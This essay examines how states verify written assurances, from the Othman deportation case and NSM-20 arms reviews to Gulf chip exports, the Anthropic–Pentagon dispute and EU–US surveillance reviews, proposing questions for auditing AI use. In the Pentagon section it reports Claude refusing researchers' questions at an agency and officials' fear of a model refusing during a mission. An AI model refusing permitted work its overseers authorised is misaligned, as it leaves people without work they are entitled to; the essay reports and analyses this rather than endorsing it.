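A government that puts such questions to Washington or Beijing will usually want the answers in writing. A written assurance is a signed statement in which one government tells another what it will or will not do. Unlike a declaration, which addresses the world at large, it has a named recipient, who normally holds something the signatory wants, such as a prisoner, a consignment of weapons or a supply of advanced chips. For the US letters annexed to the 2023 Data Privacy Framework, it is personal data sent from the European Union to the United States. The recipient has no right to inspect unless the text grants one, but it can hold something back if it believes the signatory has broken its word.

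### What goes into an assurance

A head of government or foreign minister can commit the whole state, but other ministers can usually commit it only within their own field. A defence minister's letter may therefore cover the armed forces but not an intelligence service that reports to someone else. Assurances, like most promises about AI, usually contain no wording that would create a legal duty. In practice, an assurance covers the people the signatory can give orders to. It does not cover contractors, or allies who receive the same data or targeting software, unless the text includes them.

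A written assurance must also state what it covers. A supplier can easily obtain a promise about the goods it supplies, because it can refuse to deliver them otherwise. But such a promise leaves the signatory free to use goods from elsewhere for the prohibited purpose, and anyone who alleges a breach must show which goods the signatory used.

Unlike a legal obligation, a political assurance does not bind later governments, and it lasts only as long as they choose to honour it. Recipients can guard against this by putting an expiry date on whatever they grant in return, so that the other state must renew its assurance to keep the benefit.

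The recipient's ability to withhold something matters only if it would discover a breach and act on it. A purely self-interested signatory will break an assurance when the gain exceeds d × a × L, where d is the chance that the recipient discovers the breach, a is the chance that it then acts, and L is what the signatory would lose. Suppose a recipient would discover half of all breaches and act on one in five of those. The signatory then has a one-in-ten chance of being penalized, so a threat to withhold $1 billion of arms deters it about as much as a certain fine of $100 million. Better monitoring raises d but not a. L also depends on what the recipient can still withhold after the breach. An arms supplier can stop later shipments and spare parts, but a state that has deported a prisoner cannot call him back.

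### The test in *Othman*

Judges have examined assurances most closely in deportation cases, where they must decide whether a promise makes it safe to hand over a particular person. The leading case is *Othman (Abu Qatada) v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided on 17 January 2012. Britain wanted to deport Omar Othman, a Jordanian cleric it considered a threat to national security. Jordan had convicted him in his absence, and its General Intelligence Directorate (GID) systematically tortured Islamist detainees. In 2005 the two governments had signed a memorandum of understanding promising proper treatment for people Britain returned. The Adaleh Centre, a Jordanian human rights organisation with British funding, was to visit him in detention.

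The Court asks whether assurances would protect the person in practice. In rare cases a country's record is so bad that no assurance can be relied on. Otherwise the Court uses eleven factors to assess the quality of the promise and whether the state's practices make it reliable. Four concern the text and its signatory: whether the Court has seen the terms, how specific they are, whether the signatory can bind the state, and whether local authorities will obey. Five concern the state's law and conduct, including its record with similar promises. The other two are whether anyone can objectively verify compliance and whether courts in the sending country have tested the assurance.

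Othman argued that a state which breaks its treaty obligation not to torture cannot be trusted with a weaker promise on the same subject. The Court disagreed, and agreed with the British judge Lord Phillips that it would be paradoxical if the need to seek assurances meant that one could not rely on them. It found Jordan's memorandum more detailed and more formal than any it had examined before. The king had approved it, senior GID officers supported it, and expert witnesses had been cross-examined about it before a British tribunal. Adaleh had never monitored a prison, but the Court thought the important thing was that the visits would take place.

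The European Court of Human Rights (2012) concluded that Jordan's assurances removed any real risk of torture, but still barred Britain from deporting Othman because a Jordanian court might convict him on evidence obtained by torture. Britain and Jordan responded in 2013 with a treaty that included safeguards against such evidence. Othman left Britain that July, and Jordanian judges acquitted him in 2014.

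Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and JUSTICE, a British legal charity, had intervened against the use of assurances. They told the Court that torturers work in secret, that a detainee cannot complain anonymously if monitors visit no one else, and that local monitors lack independence. They also argued that neither government has any incentive to reveal a breach, because the receiving state would be admitting a violation and the sending state would jeopardise its next deportation. After the judgment, the three organisations said it could have serious consequences for human rights protection in Europe (Human Rights Watch, 2012).

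### Which factors carry over to AI

| Factor in *Othman* | Jordan's assurances | A promise about AI surveillance or targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of terms | The Court read the memorandum | Carries over; a president can add secret objectives to Executive Order 14086 |
| Specific wording | Listed a returnee's rights | Carries over; "major" operations would score badly |
| Signatory's authority | The king approved | Carries over; Trump and Xi have the authority |
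| Obedience lower down | Senior GID officers gave support | Carries over to military units, agencies and contractors |
| Legality of the conduct at home | Torture was already illegal, so the Court was more sceptical | Carries over; NSPM-11 bars surveillance that is already unlawful |
| Relations and past promises | Long and friendly relations with Britain | Carries over, but most AI promises are too recent to have a record |
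| Membership of the European Convention | Jordan was not a member | Relevant only to European states |
| Objective verification | Visits to a known detainee | Largely fails |
| Protection within the state | Weak | Carries over as the strength of domestic watchdogs |
| Earlier ill-treatment of the person | Othman said that Jordan had tortured him | Carries over as earlier spying on the recipient's citizens |
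| Scrutiny by the sending state's courts | A tribunal heard both sides | Possible, but most of the evidence would be secret |

Of the safeguards in Othman's case, verification is the hardest to apply to promises about AI. Adaleh had one man to visit, at a known place, and he could tell its doctors what had happened to him. An unlawful search or an unapproved strike rarely leaves such a witness. The Court also expected Othman's fame to protect him, because Jordan would fear an international outcry. A Canadian court had observed in another case that notoriety does not help if nobody ever learns of the torture. The European judges answered that Jordan had accepted monitoring, but that answer does not apply to a promise about AI that nobody monitors.

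Judges give less weight to a promise not to do something illegal, because a state that already ignores its own law may ignore the promise too. By that reasoning, a promise to keep a human in control of strikes where no law requires it would carry more weight, but no domestic court would punish an officer for breaking that promise.

### Arms for assurances: National Security Memorandum 20

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20) on 8 February 2024, while members of Congress were pressing him about civilian deaths in Gaza. It required the State Department to obtain "credible and reliable" written assurances that foreign governments would use US arms in accordance with international humanitarian law and would not arbitrarily obstruct American humanitarian aid. Recipients already had to obey that law, so the memorandum mainly added scrutiny. The State and Defense Departments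 had 90 days to report to Congress on whether partners were abiding by their assurances (Just Security, 2024). If officials doubted an assurance, their options ranged from requesting a new one to suspending deliveries.

The first report covered Israel and six other countries in armed conflict. Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, signed its letter of assurance in March 2024, and the report reached Congress on 10 May, two days late. According to Just Security's *Key Takeaways from Biden Administration Report on Israeli Use of US Weapons*, the administration found it "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used American weapons in ways that violated humanitarian law or fell short of best practice for protecting civilians. It still accepted Israel's assurances as credible and reliable, so deliveries could continue. Kingston and Flaherty (2024) of ABC News quoted the explanation that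 the departments did "not have complete information to verify" whether Israel had used American weapons in specific incidents.

The Israeli army held much of that information, such as which aircraft dropped which bomb and why. Under a promise about AI, the military would likewise hold the logs of human approval.

Critics on one side thought the administration had avoided the obvious conclusion. Former State Department officials noted that it had made no specific legal determinations. Spraragen (2024) complained in *Report Assessing Credibility of Israeli Assurances Pursuant to NSM-20*, an issue brief for the lobby group J Street, that it had made none despite raising "extremely serious" concerns. The head of Oxfam America called the report a slap in the face to the organisations that had supplied first-hand evidence, according to Common Dreams (2024). Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator who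 supported the memorandum, also expressed disappointment in a statement from the Office of Senator Chris Murphy.

Two senior Republicans, Michael McCaul and James Risch, wanted Biden to repeal the memorandum. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Risch Call For Biden, Blinken to Repeal National Security Memorandum 20*, they objected that it contained no objective standard for "credible and reliable" and so was open to inconsistent interpretation. The objection is fair, because without a threshold officials could accept the evidence of violations and still accept the promise. This also helps explain why the other critics were dissatisfied.

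The administration was also judging a partner it wanted to keep arming, which is the incentive problem that the interveners in *Othman* had described. That month it did hold back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs because of Israel's plans to attack Rafah, but it did so as a matter of policy, without finding that Israel had broken its assurances. A formal finding would have made the other deliveries much harder to justify.

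The Trump administration rescinded NSM-20 in February 2025, about a year after Biden signed it. Recipients still had the same duties under international humanitarian law, but the United States gave up its procedure for judging their written assurances.

### Chips for the Gulf

The United States has strong leverage as a supplier of advanced AI chips, since American companies design most of them and Washington controls their export. Until 2025 it blocked large sales to the Gulf states because it feared the chips would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). In 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 chips each for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). On 23 November 2026 it announced a much larger deal with Qatar.

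Qatar may receive up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with 100,000 for QAI, its national AI company, and 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists requirements on physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, which establish who is renting a data centre's computers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, will monitor compliance.

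BIS tests such promises partly through end-use checks. Before BIS grants a licence, an official may visit the buyer to confirm that it exists and has a plausible use for the goods. After delivery, an official may return to see whether the goods are still there. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates do much of this work. They need the host government's cooperation, which China for years gave slowly or not at all. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would put a company on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to the company harder, if its government blocked a check for 60 days. After another 60 days BIS could begin moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut off supply. China began to allow more checks, and that December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List.

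End-use checks work well for a promise not to pass chips on. If 1% of Qatar's 300,000 chips disappeared, an officer who checked 300 serial numbers chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes the officer picks the sample and nobody has altered the records. Even if every chip were in its rack, the officer would not know what it had been used for.

The terms for the UAE are more generous. BIS set them out in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, July 2026). Government agencies there, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced chips without a licence. So can eight American companies and, until 6 April 2027, the Emirati firms G42 and Core42. BIS cited the UAE's commitment to effective export controls and the work of BIS's export control officer there, who focuses on diversion through the country's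 ports and trading networks.

After April, G42 and Core42 must obtain fresh approval unless they have become US companies. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that export control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how a firm could satisfy it. It might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake or putting sensitive work under a separate board. June Park, a political economist, said in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) that this grey area would last as long as Washington saw commercial interest and no evidence of risk. The deadline gives the United States a regular occasion to withhold chips, but because the condition is vague, it can also renew access without showing that anyone has met a standard.

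Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing any. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies based in China and certain other countries with significant computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to rate chips. This is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS expects exporters to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, and a data centre that later starts such a service needs authorisation for the chips it already has.

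BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. But its new rule gives up one source of access by abolishing the validated end-user scheme for data centres, which let operators avoid individual licences if they accepted conditions that included on-site reviews by American officials (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

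All of these conditions are mainly meant to keep computing power from China and other US rivals. BIS's general end-use rules still apply in the UAE, but they mostly concern weapons of mass destruction and military users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither the July rule nor the Qatar announcement specifically limits what the host's own security services may do with the chips. A government that feared Emirati surveillance of its citizens would learn nothing about that surveillance from a clean end-use check. Washington could use the same leverage to demand a promise on surveillance or targeting, but it has not announced one.

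### The Pentagon and "all lawful use"

No foreign government supplies the AI models on which the American armed forces rely, so none can make delivery conditional on how the models are used. An American company, Anthropic, tried to set such conditions. It had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms that would permit all lawful use. Officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. The two sides therefore seemed to agree about what the Pentagon would do, but not about who would decide what the terms meant.

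What counts as "lawful" depends on how government lawyers interpret statutes, sometimes in secret. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government came to interpret its power to collect records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation as covering nearly all Americans' telephone records. The public learned of this from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and an appeals court rejected that interpretation in 2015. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that agencies can currently buy Americans' location and browsing data without a warrant, and that AI could combine these purchases into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. An official could truthfully deny conducting unlawful surveillance while doing what Amodei meant by mass surveillance.

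The Pentagon itself writes much of the policy on weapons. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published a clause that bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department relaxed its policy, the clause would forbid less. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, which would prevent this if the Pentagon and the courts read the contract the same way. But the directive in force at the time did not require a human in the loop either.

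The government argued that elected leaders and their commanders, rather than a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful military tool. It also had evidence of a practical problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Officials feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. This is a serious objection to letting a company enforce limits during an operation, but a weaker one to agreeing on definitions beforehand.

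The limit on surveillance offered foreigners little protection, because it covered only people in the United States. Amodei said that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so even if the company had won completely, the Pentagon could still have used Claude to search the messages of Germans or Brazilians. The limit on autonomous weapons might have protected foreign civilians, but Anthropic justified it mainly by saying that current models were too unreliable, so it could have dropped the limit once it judged them reliable enough.

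On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company sued in two courts. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and issued a permanent injunction. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court found the designation invalid under one of the statutes and ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

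On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second refers to "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority therefore did not require a hostile motive. It held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model after delivery. It also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malice.

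Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling by mid-November, but the exclusion remained in force for Pentagon contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government may now be able to use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. A company that wants to hold the Pentagon to a limit on surveillance or targeting must weigh the risk of losing its defence business.

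## What does a joint review find out?

The European Union has more leverage over Washington than Anthropic did, because thousands of American companies want to receive Europeans' personal data and the EU can make those transfers much harder. It has used this leverage to obtain joint reviews, in which its officials question American ones about US surveillance promises. These are the fullest working example of joint review, but they cover surveillance in general, whatever software the agencies use, rather than AI in particular.

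The promises now under review support the Data Privacy Framework (DPF). On 10 July 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted an "adequacy decision", a formal finding that personal data is adequately protected when sent to American companies certified under the framework. The finding depends heavily on Executive Order 14086, which requires signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate. The Commission must review the decision periodically, starting after one year, and may suspend or repeal it if protection falls short.

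### Two days in Washington

According to the European Commission's *First periodic review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2024), officials prepared by sending questionnaires to nine non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union, about changes in American law and oversight, and to nine trade associations about how certified companies were complying. The reviewers also met the non-governmental organisations online on 9 July 2024. The public could comment too, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that their 40 comments arrived between 9 August and 6 September. The meeting with American officials was over by then, so nobody could put the comments to them face to face.

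The meeting took place in Washington on 18 and 19 July. Didier Reynders, the EU's justice commissioner, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, opened it. The EU team consisted of Commission officials and five representatives of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's privacy regulators work together. The Americans sent people from the Departments of Commerce, State, Justice and Transportation, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices companies' privacy promises, and from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. The intelligence community's inspector general was represented, and members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog, attended. The Commission's list of participants did not include the National Security Agency (NSA) or the CIA.

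For each topic, an official or outside organisation gave a short presentation and then answered questions. The first day covered companies' conduct and the second covered government access to data, so the reviewers had one day for all of American signals intelligence. AI came up only in connection with companies, for example in an FTC case about a pharmacy chain's use of facial recognition. The Commission's findings on the intelligence agencies do not mention AI.

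### What the reviewers learned about government access

The reviewers mostly confirmed that the United States had set up what it had promised. The agencies had written and published procedures for applying the executive order, and had trained their staff in it. ODNI's civil liberties officer said she had checked the 2023 list of intelligence priorities against the order's permitted objectives. The government said that the president had not used his power to add objectives. The attorney general had appointed eight judges to a new review court for foreigners' complaints, but the court was untested because no European had yet complained.

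However, the law underlying the order had changed. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures each year, but not the individual targets. In April 2024 Congress renewed the section for two years. It improved privacy by permanently banning the collection of messages that merely mention a target's address. But it also added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and extended the duty to cooperate to any service provider with access to communications equipment, with a few exceptions, such as hotels and restaurants.

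Campaigners feared that this wording could reach many American businesses. The Justice Department told Congress that it would apply the wording only to the type of provider at issue in an earlier court case, which meant an "extremely small" number of technology companies. The reviewers therefore examined a second unilateral commitment, the department's promise not to use all the power that Congress had just given it.

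The number of Section 702 targets rose from 245,073 in 2022 to 268,590 in 2023, an increase of almost 10%, according to published statistics. ODNI said such figures change with world events, operational priorities, technical capabilities and other factors. The total cannot show whether any particular target was justified. It also would not show how much AI had extended an agency's reach, because software can analyze each target's messages more thoroughly without changing the number of targets.

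Campaigners also raised the agencies' purchases of personal data from commercial brokers. American officials confirmed that Executive Order 14086 does not cover purchases, since it applies only to signals intelligence. The Commission replied that certified companies may pass data on only after giving people notice and a choice, and under a contract that preserves the same protection. In its report on the review, the EDPB (2024) doubted that a company could easily impose such a contract in this situation, and warned that purchases could bypass the order's safeguards.

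The Commission's findings include only one specific case of misuse by an intelligence agency, and it came from a report by the NSA's inspector general that an employee had used a signals intelligence tool for unauthorised purposes. The reviewers uncovered no misuse themselves, and a meeting of this kind gave them no real way to do so.

### What stayed out of reach

The reviewers could not learn which type of company the widened law was meant to cover. A classified annex for Congress named the companies, and the government had blacked out the relevant passages in the published court opinions. The EDPB objected that this left part of the law secret. It added that even a few companies might hold a very large amount of data.

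The European reviewers also received no worked examples of how an agency decides that a search is necessary and proportionate, although learning how agencies do this was a central purpose of the review. The European Commission said it would appreciate the chance to discuss some next time. The EDPB wrote more bluntly that it was "not in a position to fully assess" how the agencies applied the two principles. It had particularly wanted to know whether their daily work had changed since the order.

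The European delegation could not check several of the answers it received. The agencies' procedures allow departures in some circumstances, such as an urgent threat. An ODNI official assured the reviewers that every departure must still comply with the order, but the EDPB could not see how that worked in practice and asked for examples. The delegation also could not check the statement that the president had added no secret objectives. Members of the American oversight board said they might be able to examine secret additions if they requested the classified information, an option the Europeans did not have.

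The clean result should reassure people about some breaches more than others. The reviewers would almost certainly have noticed if the United States had failed to appoint judges or publish procedures. But a day of presentations probably would not have exposed an agency that was quietly collecting more than it needed. If the meeting had a 5% chance of exposing such an agency, someone who thought overcollection was 20% likely beforehand should still have thought it about 19% likely afterwards.

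The Commission's three formal recommendations were all about companies. It asked the Commerce Department to make fuller use of its tools for monitoring them, the FTC to investigate more on its own initiative, and both to write joint guidance with European regulators. It made no recommendations about the intelligence agencies, but promised to closely watch the oversight board's forthcoming reports, further changes to Section 702 and appointments to the board.

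### Why the next review is three years away

The DPF's predecessor, the Privacy Shield, was reviewed every year. EU data protection law requires a review at least every four years, and the European Commission proposed reviewing the DPF every three. It reasoned that one year had produced too little experience to judge how the safeguards worked, and that a longer interval would leave time for the American oversight reports to appear. Alberto Di Felice of DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies, told IAPP that the longer interval was a tangible sign of strong cooperation. The EDPB was pleased that the Commission had not chosen the four-year maximum but wanted a review "within three years or less". It also wanted the Commission to assess the situation soon after the next renewal of Section 702, due in 2026.

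The Commission's argument makes sense for a new complaints system that nobody has used. It is weaker for surveillance, which was already happening every day. If a breach is equally likely to begin at any point between reviews, it runs for an average of six months before an annual review and eighteen months before a three-yearly one.

Waiting for the American reports was also risky. Campaigners had warned the reviewers that the oversight board might soon have too few members to act. Board members replied that they did not expect this, and that the board's oversight projects could continue even if it happened. In January 2025, about six months after the meeting, President Trump removed three members and the board lost its quorum. The Commission can still ask questions or suspend the framework at any time, but its next scheduled chance to question American officials is in about 2027.

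### Was it really joint?

Kenneth Propp, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's law school, told IAPP that the exercise was "effectively a unilateral inspection by the European Union of the United States". He added that it was unusual for one jurisdiction to look so deeply into another's activities, though the EU does so for all its adequacy findings.

He was right that the review ran in one direction. European officials asked the questions, and the Commission alone wrote the conclusions and could act on them. No American delegation went to Brussels to ask how French or German intelligence services treat Americans' messages. The EU could not have answered fully for those services, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The one reciprocal element is that the US attorney general may open the American complaints system only to countries whose laws give Americans'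 data appropriate safeguards. He designated the EU on 30 June 2023 and can withdraw the designation.

"Inspection" is too strong a word for this review, though. Arms inspectors enter sites and examine equipment or records, while the EU's reviewers heard presentations and read mostly public documents. Only the Americans had to answer questions, but they decided which officials came and what those officials could discuss, and they controlled nearly all the evidence.

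Even a state with a strong economic reason to cooperate may not concede much more than this. Governments that endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI have no comparable leverage, so a review among them would probably have to be mutual. Each government would then have to answer the same questions about its own forces, which might lead it to ask less probing ones.

### Same promises, different verdicts

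The Privacy Shield shows that repeated successful reviews guarantee little. The European Commission approved it in July 2016, relying on letters from the US government and a 2014 presidential directive that limited signals intelligence. The Commission reviewed it in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and each time concluded that the United States was still providing adequate protection. On 16 July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in *Schrems II*, a case named after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems.

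The reviewers spent much of their effort checking whether the United States was putting the promised arrangements in place. One arrangement was an Ombudsperson at the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. An acting official filled the post for more than two years. In December 2018 the Commission asked Washington to nominate a permanent Ombudsperson by the end of February 2019. Washington did, the Senate confirmed Keith Krach that June, and the 2019 review recorded an improvement.

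The judges asked whether the post would protect anyone even with a permanent official in it. They found that the Ombudsperson was part of the State Department, had no adequate guarantee of independence, and could not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies. They also found that Section 702 did not sufficiently limit surveillance of foreigners, and that the 2014 directive gave people no rights they could enforce in an American court. The Court reached these findings by measuring the American system, largely as the Commission and an Irish court had described it, against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and did not need secret evidence or a broken promise to do so.

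The Commission had been checking whether the United States did what it had promised, and the Court decided that the promises were inadequate even if kept. Both could be right on the facts. The Commission's error was legal, since it is also supposed to judge whether the promises are adequate when it makes an adequacy decision.

The Commission may have made that error more easily because it had negotiated the Privacy Shield, and a negative review would have disrupted transfers to more than 5,000 companies. The governments in *Othman* had a similar reason not to look hard for breaches. The privacy regulators had no deal to defend and were harder to satisfy, although some of them had attended the same meetings. In 2017 they threatened to take the Privacy Shield to court, and in 2019 they said they still could not conclude that the Ombudsperson had sufficient powers.

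President Biden issued Executive Order 14086 largely in response to the Schrems II judgment, and its review court, unlike the Ombudsperson, can make decisions that bind the intelligence agencies. The EDPB considers the order a real improvement but still sees gaps in the US commitments. For example, bulk collection does not require independent approval in advance, and the court that supervises Section 702 cannot enforce the order. Both gaps would remain even if a joint review found full compliance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, has since challenged the new framework in the EU courts.

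States checking promises about military AI have no equivalent of the Court of Justice to rule that a promise is too weak. If they review a state's compliance with the Political Declaration, they may find that state fully compliant because the text forbids so little. They would first need to agree on what conduct is adequate.

### An overseer inside the Treasury

The EU has a stronger arrangement for one category of data, messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries these messages, to hand over records for tracing terrorist money. This became the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP). SWIFT kept copies of all relevant messages in the United States until the end of 2009, then moved to a system with separate European and US zones, which left some messages stored only in Europe. The Treasury now needed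 European agreement to be sure of getting those messages. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement and approved a revised one, which took effect on 1 August 2010. Unlike the promises behind the DPF, it is a binding international agreement, and it lets outsiders supervise the searches.

The Treasury must send a copy of each data request to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible before SWIFT may comply. An analyst who wants to search the data must enter a reason to believe the subject is linked to terrorism, and the system is built to refuse a search without one. Overseers then examine the search. SWIFT appoints three of them full time and the Commission appoints another. They can watch searches as they happen, ask for more justification or block them. The Treasury passes on results only after the overseers have finished.

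The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) records that Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches between December 2018 and November 2021, and that the overseers verified every one within a working day. The overseers queried 697 searches, or about one in 43, and blocked 114, or one in 261, because the search terms were too broad. The published figures do not separate the EU appointee's decisions from those of SWIFT's overseers, but all of them, including the EU appointee, had blocked searches. Europol handled 33 requests from the Treasury in the same period and took about two days on each.

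For the sixth joint review, the EU team sent the Treasury a questionnaire, visited Europol on 8 March 2022 and spent 29 and 30 March at the Treasury. It had access to the logs of every search in the review period, examined 20 randomly chosen searches in detail and found no violation.

A sample of 20 is weak evidence on its own. If 1% of all the searches had broken the rules, the team would have had an 82% chance of picking 20 that complied. As with the chips in Qatar, it would have needed a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one violation. The reviewers could be satisfied with 20 mainly because the overseers had already looked at all 29,807. The visit checked that this continuous supervision was working.

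| | DPF review, 2024 | TFTP, 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EU decision relying on US promises | Binding EU–US agreement |
| Data covered | Personal data sent to certified companies | Bank messages, for counter-terrorism only |
| Individual searches examined | None | All by overseers, 20 again by reviewers |
| Power to stop a search | None | Overseers can block it |
| EU's main sanction | Suspend transfers | Suspend or end the agreement |

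The Treasury still withheld some information. Everyone on the EU team signed a non-disclosure agreement backed by criminal or civil penalties. They could read certain documents only on the premises, and some details of the 20 searches stayed secret because investigations were continuing. The Treasury checked the report for classified information before publication. The European Commission insisted that none of this hampered the review. The Treasury also refuses to publish detailed figures on the volume of data it receives, arguing that terrorists could use them to avoid the message types and regions it watches.

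The volume matters because the overseers control searches, not the amount of data sent to the United States. Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, then the agency's privacy watchdog, described "a massive, regular, data transfer" that is hard to reconcile with the duty to keep requests narrow, according to Statewatch's *EU-USA*. Oversight is also weaker after a search. The European Commission's *Joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) suggested that the Treasury adopt written procedures for deciding how long it still needs the data analysts have extracted.

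An overseer in one building also cannot see what happens elsewhere. In September 2013, reports based on Edward Snowden's documents alleged that the NSA had gained direct access to SWIFT's network. The European Parliament called for suspending the agreement. The Commission questioned the Treasury, received assurances, and ended its inquiries that November without finding a breach. The overseers' records could not show whether the allegation was true, because an NSA operation would not have passed through the Treasury's search system.

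The design works partly because both sides benefit from the searches. Almost half of the programme's leads in the period under review went to Europol and EU member states. It also helps that the programme has a single purpose and that its database is not connected to any other. An intelligence agency that spies on the EU's own governments would have much more to lose by letting an EU official watch. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between proving compliance and giving away secrets.

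### What a review would have to ask about AI

The Commission could ask about AI at its next review without a new agreement, because the review covers every aspect of how the framework operates. The US government could decline to answer. The review would also leave out most military uses, since the framework concerns personal data that comes from the EU. Within those limits, a useful review would cover at least the following.

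| Subject | Question | Evidence to request | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use | Which AI models process Europeans' data, and has anyone trained them on it? | A dated inventory, open to reviewers with security clearance | A model missing from the inventory |
| Purposes | Which approved intelligence priority does each model serve, and can it propose targets? | The written authorisation for each use | A real purpose different from the stated one |
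| Query logs | How many searches did software start without a person's instruction? | A random sample that the reviewers choose | Searches outside the logged system |
| Error rates | How often does the model wrongly flag someone or mistranslate a message? | Test results by language and task | Mistakes that nobody traced |
| Human review | How often do analysts reject a model's suggestion, and after how long? | Rejection rates and decision times | How carefully an analyst looked |

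An inventory of models would need dates and version numbers because a supplier can change a model's abilities with an update. Reviewers would need to examine training as closely as use. The Treasury must delete unextracted bank messages within five years, but deleting a message does not remove what a model has already learned from it, so reviewers would have to ask whether retention limits apply to models too.

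The purpose of a search is harder to record when software decides what to search for next. In the Treasury's system, a person justifies each search. An analyst might instead give an AI agent one justification, and the agent might then run hundreds of searches under it on relatives, colleagues and strangers. Reviewers should ask whether the agency assesses necessity and proportionality only once, when the analyst starts the task, or again each time the agent searches for a new person.

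Automated searching could overwhelm the kind of oversight that the Treasury accepts. Its analysts averaged 828 searches a month, roughly 40 per working day, which four overseers can read. Software running one search a second would pass the Treasury's three-year total in a little over eight hours. If the overseers questioned the same proportion of searches as before, they would have about 2,000 to follow up every day. Random sampling works much better at this scale, because a sample of about 300 searches with no violations supports the same conclusion whether the total is thirty thousand or thirty million. But the reviewers must draw the sample themselves from a complete log. Since 2024, American law has required the FBI to report to Congress how many of its Section 702 queries it ran in batches, so a request for similar figures on AI would have a precedent.

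An agency could quote a high accuracy figure and still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a model screens 10 million people, 100 of whom are genuine suspects. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in every thousand of the others. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of the people it flagged would be innocent. Reviewers therefore need to know how many people the model screens and how many of those it flags turn out to be genuine suspects, as well as its test scores. They should ask for results in European languages, because a model that works well in English may make more mistakes in Hungarian or Maltese.

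Analysts may catch these mistakes, or they may approve whatever the screen shows. A low rejection rate is consistent with either. An overseer could find out by slipping deliberately wrong suggestions into an analyst's queue and counting how many the analyst approves.

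## Can a foreign state rely on the promising state's own watchdogs?

Testing analysts by slipping wrong suggestions into their queues requires a security clearance and access to the agency. Foreign officials normally have neither, but the promising state's own watchdogs may have both. They can also read secret records without handing them to another government, which eases the trade-off between proof and secrecy. The European Commission relied on several American watchdogs when it approved the Data Privacy Framework. But a foreign government that relies on another state's watchdogs has to trust one part of that state to report honestly on another, and Congress set up most of the American ones to protect Americans.

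### What the American bodies can see and order

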